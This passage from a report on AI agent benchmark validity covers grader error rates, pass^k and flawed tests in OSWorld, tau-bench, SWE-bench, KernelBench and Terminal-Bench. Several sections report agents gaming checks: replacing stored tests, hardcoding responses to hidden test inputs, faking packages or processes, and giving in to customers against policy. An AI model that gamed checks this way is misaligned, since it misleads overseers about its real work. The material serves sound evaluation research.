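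OSWorld also tests whether the agent can guess what an instruction means. One task asks it to align "the first textbox" on several slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous to be fair. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating the software. Human testers completed 72% of the original tasks, so Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because a tester who guesses correctly passes an ambiguous task.

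A major revision in July 2025, OSWorld-Verified, corrected many tasks. Epoch AI's percentages describe a version released after that, so the revision did not make the graphical interface necessary. The official leaderboard separates agents by their tools. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the group without special tools for running code. That score is better evidence of skill with the interface, but an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw some models without code tools install Python packages.

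*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a separate benchmark of 108 longer tasks, designed mainly to test how well agents operate a graphical interface. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI. However, developers can give their agents other tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) present results for agents that combine clicking with typed commands, while the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. Two scores on OSWorld 2.0 may therefore reflect different skills. Somebody could repeat Li and colleagues' experiment on OSWorld 2.0 to find out how far its tasks depend on the screen.

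Li and colleagues tried to solve the problem by designing 114 tasks to require both the graphical interface and typed commands. They tested this by removing each in turn. Agents with only the graphical interface passed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and agents with only commands passed at most 3.5%, compared with 35.1% for the best model when it had both in the same scaffold. The 1.8% is weaker evidence that the tasks require commands, because Li and colleagues attribute it to screenshots filling up the model's context window, the limited amount of material it can process at once. With a larger window, an agent might have finished some of these tasks through the graphical interface alone.

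### Customers who do not take no for an answer

τ-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's policy. In reality, some customers will press for refunds that the policy forbids, but only some of the benchmark's simulated customers do so.

Kirgis and colleagues studied this behaviour separately. From the 25 tasks left after their audit of the benchmark, they took the 13 in which the customer is instructed to push for an exception. They then used a language model to read the logs and flag each run in which the policy forbade the request, the customer tried to persuade the agent, and the agent gave in. It did not flag violations unrelated to persuasion, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

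GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks, but an airline would want to know about a difference close to that size.

An agent that grants a forbidden refund should fail the task, so the benchmark does test resistance to persuasion to some extent. But the average score doesn't show how well an agent resists. Suppose one agent passes 10 of the 12 ordinary tasks and 3 of the 13 with pushy customers, while another passes 3 ordinary tasks and 10 with pushy customers. Both pass 13 of 25, or 52%. An airline whose customers often argue should prefer the second agent, but it would need separate scores for the two kinds of task to know that.

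### What correlations between tests can show

So far, the evidence has come from reading tasks and logs closely or from changing the conditions of a test. Another approach is to check a benchmark's convergent and discriminant validity statistically. Scores on a coding benchmark, for example, should correlate more strongly with scores on other coding tests than with scores on a history quiz.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) expresses a model's test scores as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of scores, f is the model's level on a few hidden capabilities, L is a table of weights for how much each test depends on each capability, and e is measurement error. For example, a score on a coding test might be 0.8 times coding ability plus 0.1 times historical knowledge, plus error. Researchers estimate the weights and the capabilities together from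 the scores of many models. Two coding tests should depend heavily on the same capability, and a history quiz should depend on it less.

A problem with using this method on language models is that larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns describes a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors are often proxies for model size. The evidence for this varies. Size explained only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, but in a smaller study by Burnell and colleagues, one factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. The more that size drives all the scores, the less we can learn about coding in particular from a correlation between two coding tests.

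Another group of researchers uses scaling laws, which predict performance from the size of a model or the computing power used to train it. Kearns objects that they ignore measurement error, so quirks of particular tests end up in their estimates of capability. In Kearns's own statistical model, which combines the two approaches, an AI model's size influences its capabilities, its capabilities influence its scores, and each score also contains some error. Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test scores. The dominant factor that seemed to stand for size disappeared, and the model fitted the data better than the standard one on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

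Applying this to agents would be harder because companies often keep the size of their leading models secret, and an agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Kearns also warns that language models are not a normal statistical population. Companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests, and new models arrive so quickly that a pattern found this year may not hold next year.

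Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, propose a method that needs results from only one system. In their example, an agent in a simulated 3D world fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If it does well on other tasks that require a lot of memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely. The evaluator labels every task with its demands, and a statistical model estimates which ability levels best explain the agent's successes and failures. An evaluator could label bug-fixing tasks by project size or by how vague the bug report is, for example. But the method can only account for demands that the evaluator has labelled.

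High correlations between benchmarks also don't establish that they test the named skill. If every coding benchmark consists of small Python bugs with automatic tests, their scores can correlate perfectly and still provide no evidence about whether maintainers would accept the code. Correlations don't reflect the level of the scores either. Suppose that three agents pass 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks, and that maintainers would accept their patches for 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is 1, although every agent's pass rate is twice its acceptance rate. Borsboom's objection also applies, since OSWorld scores could correlate with scores on other tests of clicking even if the agents had solved every OSWorld task by typing.

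## Necessary and sufficient conditions for success

Even a well-chosen set of bugs works as a test only if agents complete the tasks because they can fix bugs and the grader correctly identifies which tasks they completed. Zhu and colleagues define these requirements as two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target skill, and outcome validity means that the agent receives a positive grade if and only if it completed the task. Each condition can fail in two directions, so an evaluation can go wrong in four ways.

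### Impossible tasks, shortcuts and bad graders

A task is impossible when even a skilled agent cannot complete it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, calls a task blocked by design if the rules forbid an action that the task requires. If every possible repair of the login bug needed a new package and the rules prohibited installing one, the task would be blocked by design, and an agent's failure would not be evidence about its skill.

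A shortcut lets an agent complete a task without using the skill being tested. For example, if a repository's history still contains the original programmers' fix for a bug, the agent can copy it. The grader is right to pass the attempt because the bug is fixed, but the pass is not evidence that the agent can fix bugs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading the repository's files is a normal part of repairing software, whereas reading a reference solution stored next to them changes what the test measures.

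An over-strict grader fails correct work, as when a hidden test insists on one wording of the error message.

An over-lenient grader passes wrong work, for example when no test uses a password made of spaces. It can also accept the wrong method. Suppose the instructions say to put the check in the function that compares passwords, so that it also protects the company's phone app, but the tests only cover the website. An agent could then pass by changing only the website's login form, which would leave the app exposed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should score the task they stated, because looser grading rewards a capability other than the one the task is said to measure.

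It can be hard to tell a shortcut from an over-lenient grader. Some τ-bench tasks involve a request for a change that the airline's policy forbids, and the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues discuss this flaw under both task validity and outcome validity. The idle agent has completed the task without any skill if the task is to leave the database alone, but the grader is too lenient if the task is to recognise the forbidden request and refuse it. The second description is closer to what an airline would want, which suggests that the grader needs repair.

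### Why task validity cannot be a strict equivalence

Taken literally, the first equivalence is too strong for almost any agent evaluation. An agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail to fix the same bug on the next, so whether it "can complete the task" has no simple yes or no answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) instead gives each task a probability of success, which depends on the agent and the grader.

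A single attempt reveals little about an agent's probability of success. An agent that fixes a bug 90% of the time is only three times as likely to succeed on one attempt as an agent that fixes it 30% of the time, but it is 243 times as likely to succeed five times in a row. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often base a published pass rate on a single run.

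Skills also come in degrees, whereas the equivalence requires a sharp line between agents that have the skill and agents that lack it. Milletarì and Kundu compare a task to a school assignment, which is harder for some students than for others. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% on another. The agent's expected score is 35% if three quarters of the tasks are of the first kind, and 65% if only one quarter are. Either score gives some indication of how much of the skill the agent has, provided that the evaluator describes the mix of tasks, but neither settles whether the agent "has the skill".

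A third difficulty is that different skills can solve the same task. One agent might fix the login fault by working out how the code handles passwords. Another might make dozens of small changes and run the project's tests after each. Both fixes are legitimate, but the second agent would struggle in a project without tests.

Some researchers have weakened the requirement that an agent succeed if and only if it has the target skill. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, adopts this requirement but then requires only that the skill be "tightly coupled" with success. Shao and colleagues keep only the condition that the skill is necessary for success. This rules out shortcuts but not impossible tasks, because if no agent can complete a task, it is trivially true that every agent that completed it had the skill.

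A requirement stated in terms of probabilities avoids these objections. For a stated set of tasks and conditions, agents with more of the skill should be more likely to complete the tasks. Agents without the skill should almost never complete them, highly skilled agents should nearly always complete them, and little besides the skill should affect these chances. The grader should pass correct work with a probability close to 1 and wrong work with a probability close to 0. If the evaluation compares agents, these two probabilities should be about the same for all of them.

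### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent did the task, a the chance that correct work passes, and b the chance that wrong work passes. The passes consist of correct work that the grader accepted and wrong work that it accepted, so the observed pass rate is

q = pa + (1 − p)b.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for language models that grade other models' answers. If a is greater than b, an evaluator who knows both can recover the true rate:

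p = (q − b)/(a − b).

This correction goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose that the hidden tests pass 85% of correct repairs and 10% of defective ones. The table shows how this affects agents of different quality.

| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of failures that are false |
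|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 32% | 4% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 11% | 14% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 1% | 60% |

The grader's errors make weak agents score too high and strong agents score too low. These effects cancel out when p = b/(1 − a + b), which is 40% here. In 1,000 attempts by an agent with that success rate, the grader fails 60 correct repairs and passes 60 defective ones, so the score is exactly right even though 120 grades are wrong.

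Differences between agents also shrink, because the observed rate rises by only a − b, or 0.75 points, for each point the true rate rises. The agents with true rates of 50% and 90% are 40 points apart, but their observed rates differ by only 30 points.

The last two columns show that, with the same grader, only 4% of the weakest agent's failures are false, compared with 60% of the strongest agent's, because the strongest agent produces so little defective work. An auditor who reads only failed attempts might therefore conclude that the grader had deteriorated when the agents had improved. To estimate a, the auditor has to find out how much of the correct work passes, which means checking some of the passes too.

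With this grader, an observed rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of 80%. The correction also magnifies statistical noise, because it divides by a − b. Even if the evaluator knows a and b exactly, error bars become a third wider when a − b is 0.75 and five times as wide when it is 0.2. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that grade agents. Its main measure of a grader's quality is a − b, averaged over tasks and expressed in percentage points, so a grader that passes everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

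Two graders with the same a − b can still produce quite different scores. A grader that passes 99% of correct work and 24% of wrong work also has a difference of 0.75, but it would give the 90% agent a score of 91.5% instead of 77.5%. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from replacing the language model inside a grader. On one set of tests, the new version wrongly accepted about 92 fewer items per run and wrongly rejected 155 more, with no clear change in F1, a common summary of accuracy. Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates.

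The formula corrects only for the grader's mistakes. If the agent repairs a login by copying the original fix, the task still counts towards p, because the agent did it. Impossible tasks lower p, and the formula does not adjust for them. If ten tasks in a hundred are impossible, an agent that completes all the others has a true rate of 90%. The example grader gives it 77.5%, and the correction raises that score to 90%.

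### When agents have different error rates

The correction can make a comparison worse if a or b differs between agents. Suppose an honest agent repairs 50% of the bugs. Its observed rate is 47.5%, which the formula correctly converts back to 50%. A second agent repairs only 40%, but when it cannot repair a bug, it often writes code that recognises the hidden tests' inputs and returns the expected answers. Half of its wrong work passes, so its observed rate is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 64%. An evaluator who assumes that b is 0.10 for both agents would calculate a corrected rate of 72%. The second agent's true rate is 10 points lower than the first's, but its observed rate is 16.5 points higher and its corrected rate is 22 points higher.

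*ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides evidence that b varies between models. It alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, which makes every pass false. GPT-5 passed 54.0% of one set based on SWE-bench, while the newer Claude models in the comparison cheated less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 54.0% does not measure GPT-5's b on ordinary bugs, because these tasks had no honest solution. But models that differ this much in how often they exploit tests probably differ in b on ordinary tasks too.

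The value of *a* can also vary without cheating. If the tests check for details of the original programmers' fix, an agent that happens to write similar code will pass more often than one whose fixes are equally good but different.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and a third language model graded the answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with an a − b of only about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

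Estimating separate error rates for each model did not make the formula reliable. The estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because the formula divides by a number as small as 0.09, which magnifies any error. A different method starts from human grades of each model's own answers and gives the automatic grader less weight when it is unreliable. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at about 15 points. These were exam questions, not agent tasks, and Fiedler chose biology as a bad case. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, but the raw grades and the shared correction both still put Gemma clearly behind.

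Knowing the error rates is not always enough either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training models, describes a related correction that used the true error rates but still failed when the wrong grades were correlated with the model's own errors.

### What repeated attempts do to grading errors

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task pass, because a customer-service agent has to succeed consistently. An attempt that the grader wrongly fails counts the same as a real failure, so a slightly too strict grader can greatly lower an agent's pass^k.

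If a grader passes correct work 95% of the time, an agent that repairs every bug every time will have an average score of 95%. Its pass^5 will be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the grading errors are independent. With the grader in the table, which passes 85% of correct work, its pass^5 would be 44%. The bug-fixing specification given earlier required a pass^3 of at least 0.8, which no agent could expect to reach with that grader, because even a flawless agent would score only 0.85³, or about 0.61.

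Some grading errors are probably close to independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, counts system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as unsuccessful attempts. If such errors affected one attempt in twenty at random, they would reduce a flawless agent's pass^5 to 77%.

Other errors are in the task itself, so they recur on every attempt. If 5% of the bugs have a test that rejects every correct repair and the other tests are perfect, the flawless agent always fails on that 5% and always passes on the rest. Its pass^5 is then 95%, the same as its average score. Kirgis and colleagues found errors of this kind in τ-Bench Airline, where some tasks relied on wrong database entries.

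Most graders probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small language model, each group responding to one mathematics question. Grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering. Xin notes that differences in question difficulty may explain some of this. The figure may not apply to agents, because short mathematical answers are easier to grade than code changes. Whatever causes the clustering, pass^k falls less when errors are concentrated on a few tasks. But if a grader wrongly fails every attempt at a task, the agent appears unable to do it, and further attempts will not reveal the mistake.

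False passes are a greater problem than false failures for pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes. An agent that never repairs the login but whose wrong work passes the tests 10% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if the false passes are independent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on reviving old software with coding agents, found far more false failures than false passes among its graders' defects, but warns that false passes can limit the accuracy that repeated attempts achieve.

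Suppose a company has an agent retry each bug until the tests pass. If the agent repairs a bug correctly in 20% of attempts and the grader is the one in the table, 17% of all attempts are correct and pass, while 8% are defective and pass. About 68% of the accepted repairs are therefore correct. Allowing more attempts produces passing repairs for more bugs, but about a third of the accepted repairs will still be defective.

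## Graders that pass wrong or empty work

The example grader in the last section passed 10% of defective repairs. A real grader's rate depends on what it checks, and some graders have passed agents that did no work. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had done the task. Some of these benchmarks have changed since.

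### Comparing the final state

Many customer-service tests compare the database after the conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. If the agent should have moved a passenger to a Tuesday flight, the grader checks that the new booking exists and that nothing else changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours this method because it is deterministic and requires no subjective judgement.

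The method works badly when the agent should change nothing, as in the τ-bench tasks where the policy forbids what the customer wants. These make up 38% of the airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing passes all of them. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. When the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, several scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and o3 at 20%. The idle agent also gets the same result on every run, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

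A correct refusal requires an unchanged database, because an agent that grants a forbidden refund has failed whatever it tells the customer. The agent must also look up the ticket, apply the airline's rule and tell the customer that no refund is possible. Checking the database can't confirm these steps, because it would look the same if the agent had crashed or had told the customer that the money was on its way.

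The flaw also makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the leaderboard, or 27 of 50 tasks. It could have completed anywhere from 8 to 27 of the 31 tasks that required more than a refusal, depending on how many of the 19 refusal tasks it passed. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two groups of tasks separately and, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, publishing the score of an agent that does nothing.

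A better remedy is to check more than the database. The second version of *τ-bench*, from 2025, can also check what the agent told the customer and whether it took required actions. An agent passes this version's airline and retail tasks only if the database is correct and the agent has given the customer all the essential information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). A refusal task could therefore require the agent to open the booking and explain the rule. But the required information has to be specific. In some of the original tasks it was as short as "4", which an agent could produce by chance or by printing everything in the database. An agent that printed everything scored 40% on the airline tasks.

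*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* estimates how accurate the second version's grader is. Two people, one of them the paper's author, labelled a sample of 120 conversations from a set of 2,160, in which the agents were built on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. They initially disagreed on 16% of the labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Weighted to represent the full set, the labels imply that the grader wrongly passed 7.0% of all conversations and wrongly failed 11.2%. The agent had failed in about 43% of conversations, so the grader passed roughly one failure in six.

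An agent can also reach the correct final state after breaking the policy along the way. For example, it might change a booking before checking the customer's identity, and the customer may turn out to be genuine. The same paper cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the actions that changed the database broke the policy, even though the final state was right.

The third version of *τ-bench*, released in March 2026, corrected tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sections and tightened the grading criteria, partly in response to outside audits. The announcement does not give a score for an agent that does nothing, but anyone who wants to rely on the new scores could easily measure it.

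### Matching text and asking a model

WebArena tests agents on websites, and many of its tasks end with a written answer. One of its grading methods searches that answer for the expected text and ignores everything else, so an agent can pass even if it surrounds the right answer with irrelevant or contradictory material. This kind of matching can also accept an answer that negates the expected text, since "not refundable" contains "refundable".

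Some WebArena tasks have no valid answer, and the language model judging them accepted an empty reply as correct. The judge also accepted wrong answers, such as one to a question about how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer was 63 minutes, but the agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that WebArena's grading flaws inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

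An evaluator can prevent padding by asking for one final answer in a stated format and grading only that. For a question without an answer, the evaluator could require the agent to identify the record or page that rules an answer out, so that a blank reply fails. It also helps to run blank, padded, and plausible but wrong answers through the grader before releasing the benchmark.

A judge can be far more lenient than WebArena's figures suggest. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also had GPT-4.1-mini read the τ²-bench conversations, including the agent's actions, and decide, without seeing the expected result, whether each was a success. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations, or about 92% of those in which the agent had failed. When asked twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

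In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, and giving it the airline's or shop's policy did not help. The strongest judge in the study passed six. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A rule that used no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. That rule would still count doing nothing as a correct refusal. It is sensible to check the database with fixed rules and use a judge only for what the rules cannot check, such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason.

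### Unit tests that miss the fault

Zhu and colleagues describe a wrong patch that passed SWE-bench's hidden tests for seaborn, a Python charting package. When fitting a curve, seaborn should ignore any point with a missing coordinate. One agent's patch instead removed missing values from the x- and y-coordinate lists separately, then raised an error if the lists differed in length. In the hidden test, every point with a missing coordinate was missing both, so the lengths always matched and the patch passed. A point with only one missing coordinate would have triggered the error.

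In a study that Zhu and colleagues summarise, Yu and colleagues added tests to find patches like this one. They found that agents had passed without fixing the bug on about 5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. The corrections changed the average score by only about two percentage points, but they changed between 24% and 41% of leaderboard entries, depending on the subset.

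Those figures cover patches that agents had already submitted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model received the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the original fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original fix on further inputs and compared the results.

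With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the original fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives, since two correct fixes can differ on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. When only differences on inputs described in the report were counted, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. The sample came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

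When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the original fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches reproduced it, so comparing the patches with that fix was essential. Without the comparison, an auditor who assumed that every successful "attack" was wrong would have blamed the tests for accepting correct code.

The remedy is to add tests that vary the conditions relevant to the bug, such as a point with one missing coordinate. Each added test should fail on the wrong patch and pass on the original fix. Rajan found that 65 of 105 tests written by a language model failed on the original fix, so adding them unchecked would have caused many correct patches to fail.

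Graders may still pass wrong work after a thorough repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks before releasing a second version. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from that version and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. One patch, for a security option that should reject untrusted arguments, rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

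### Random inputs that vary too little

KernelBench tests whether agents can write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. A kernel has to produce the same results as a reference program and run faster. The grader generates random numbers, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs. The agent can't anticipate these inputs as it might a few fixed ones, but they only test the properties that the random generator varies.

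KernelBench tested kernels on inputs with different values but the same size and memory layout. One kernel it accepted split a sum among parallel workers and would have read uninitialized memory if the input had fewer numbers than there were workers. Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand, ran them on a larger published collection, and found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The kernels all came from one project, so the error could be larger or smaller for other agents.

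Random inputs can also fail to test the calculation. One task includes the function relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If all the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always outputs 0 passes. Another task averages the output of softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel that just returns 1/n is correct, but writing it requires none of the skill the task is supposed to test.

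The inputs therefore need to vary in size and memory layout as well as value, and to include cases where the correct output changes. Later work by Lange and colleagues, robust-kbench, includes more diverse inputs. Evaluators can also test a grader by damaging correct answers on purpose. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, for example by scaling the numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, although attacks by language models had exposed none of them. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it passed results that lacked the locations of the minima.

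### Tests within the agent's reach

Even good tests are useless if the agent can change them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in the environment where the agent worked. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could still replace them. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any jobs. This does not imply that any published SWE-Lancer score came from replaced tests.

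Similarly, KernelBench's grader ran the reference program before the agent's kernel in the same process, so the correct results could still be in memory when the kernel ran. Zhu and colleagues also found a gap between agent and grader when they repaired CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark.

The obvious remedy is to separate the grader from the agent's environment. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs the grader in a fresh environment that the agent never touches, and the harness copies over only the files that the task asks for. Copying too many files can undo this separation. In one bug-fixing task, the harness at first copied the whole project folder, including test files that the agent could have altered.

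Zeng and colleagues measured the benefit on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Before the separation, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts to pass without doing the task. Separation reduced this rate to 30.1%. They then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, alternately search for and repair remaining weaknesses for up to 15 rounds, which reduced the rate to 12.1%. Agents that tried to do the tasks properly still succeeded about as often, in 91.2% of attempts compared with 93.1% before.

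Separation prevents tampering, but it does not make a lenient test stricter. When Claude Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts after separation and 63.1% after all the repairs. Evaluators therefore need separation and better tests, and should hide the grader's code from the agent.

### How many tasks are exposed

Before making these repairs, Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks. They told agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass without solving the task, but did not show them the grader's code. A language model then read the passing attempts and discarded the roughly one quarter in which the agent had done the work properly. The remaining 3,632 attempts covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the most widely used collections, agents passed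 47 of 89 tasks this way.

In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or substituting a program that printed the three resolutions. In another, the agent had to write a script to diagnose failing disks, and the script guessed each disk's health from its name. These graders checked for signs of the work that are easy to fake. Stronger tests would use the display to take a screenshot at each resolution and give the disks uninformative names.

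The 22% is approximate. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 exposed tasks by hand and found no mistakes, but other editions of the audit have different totals. Rajan cites one with 323 exposed tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. Stronger attackers might also find more exposed tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026). This left at least 19 of the 47 exposed tasks unchanged. Most of the agents that the maintainers compared scored higher on the new version, which suggests that many of the fixes removed obstacles to correct work. A later release, version 4.1, held up better when Rajan attacked it. Only 2 of 62 tasks accepted a false solution, both from an attacker that had seen the tests.

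Zeng and colleagues instructed their agents to cheat, so the audit measures how many tasks an agent could pass without solving them if it tried, not how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. Rajan checked passing attempts from ordinary runs on public leaderboards. Four of 142 passes on Terminal-Bench 2 were wrong (2.8%), even though Rajan had mostly chosen tasks with weak tests. On DeepSWE, a 2026 coding benchmark, 12 of 1,344 passing patches were wrong (0.9%). Language models made the final judgements, and Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds.

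TestJack, another audit that Rajan discusses, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two studies examined different models and attempts, but much of the gap may come from how they define a wrong patch. TestJack rejects a patch if it fails a new test that the original solution passes. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or about 40%, behaved differently from the original solution on a stated requirement. Two language models both judged 47 of these to be wrong, and a stricter review confirmed that 12 were wrong, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The rate of false passes on DeepSWE could therefore be below 1% or above 40%, depending mostly on whether a patch has to match the original solution on every stated requirement.

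## Tests and instructions that fail correct work

A new test that catches wrong patches may also reject some correct ones. For example, a hidden test might accept only one wording of a login error message. That test would be fair if the bug report had specified that wording.

Benchmarks built from real projects are prone to failing correct work because the programmers who fixed each bug wrote the tests to check their own fix. The tests may therefore rely on names, formats and messages that another programmer would have no reason to choose.

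In one Django task, a date field crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year, and the person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop. The hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does with other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call tests overspecified if they would fail a correct fix that competent developers could plausibly write. The developers are assumed to work on the project and to have read the task, but not to have seen the tests or the original fix. By this standard, a test may check requirements that the task doesn't state, as long as a careful reader would infer them. For example, a developer who knows Python can be expected to use the standard error type for an invalid value.

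### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known count of such faults is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026 when the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

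OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details (OpenAI calls these "narrow" tests). In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned ("wide" tests). The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Users wanted its program diagrams to include type hints, which note what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmers wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for this, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If an agent gives its function any other name, the import fails and the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

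The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics package, check more than the agent is asked to fix. The original programmers fixed three reported faults in one function at the same time. The benchmark gives the agent only the third report, which says that the function misses a solution equal to zero, but the tests cover all three faults. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the fault they were given but failed the task because they hadn't fixed the other two.

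The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. A test that rejects correct work is one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so this selection favored problems with such tests. The other 362 problems must contain fewer of them, since o3 solved those problems consistently. Some readers still applied the figure to the whole benchmark. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

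The 82 problems are 16% of the full set of 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362, and some of those may reject correct solutions that o3 never wrote.

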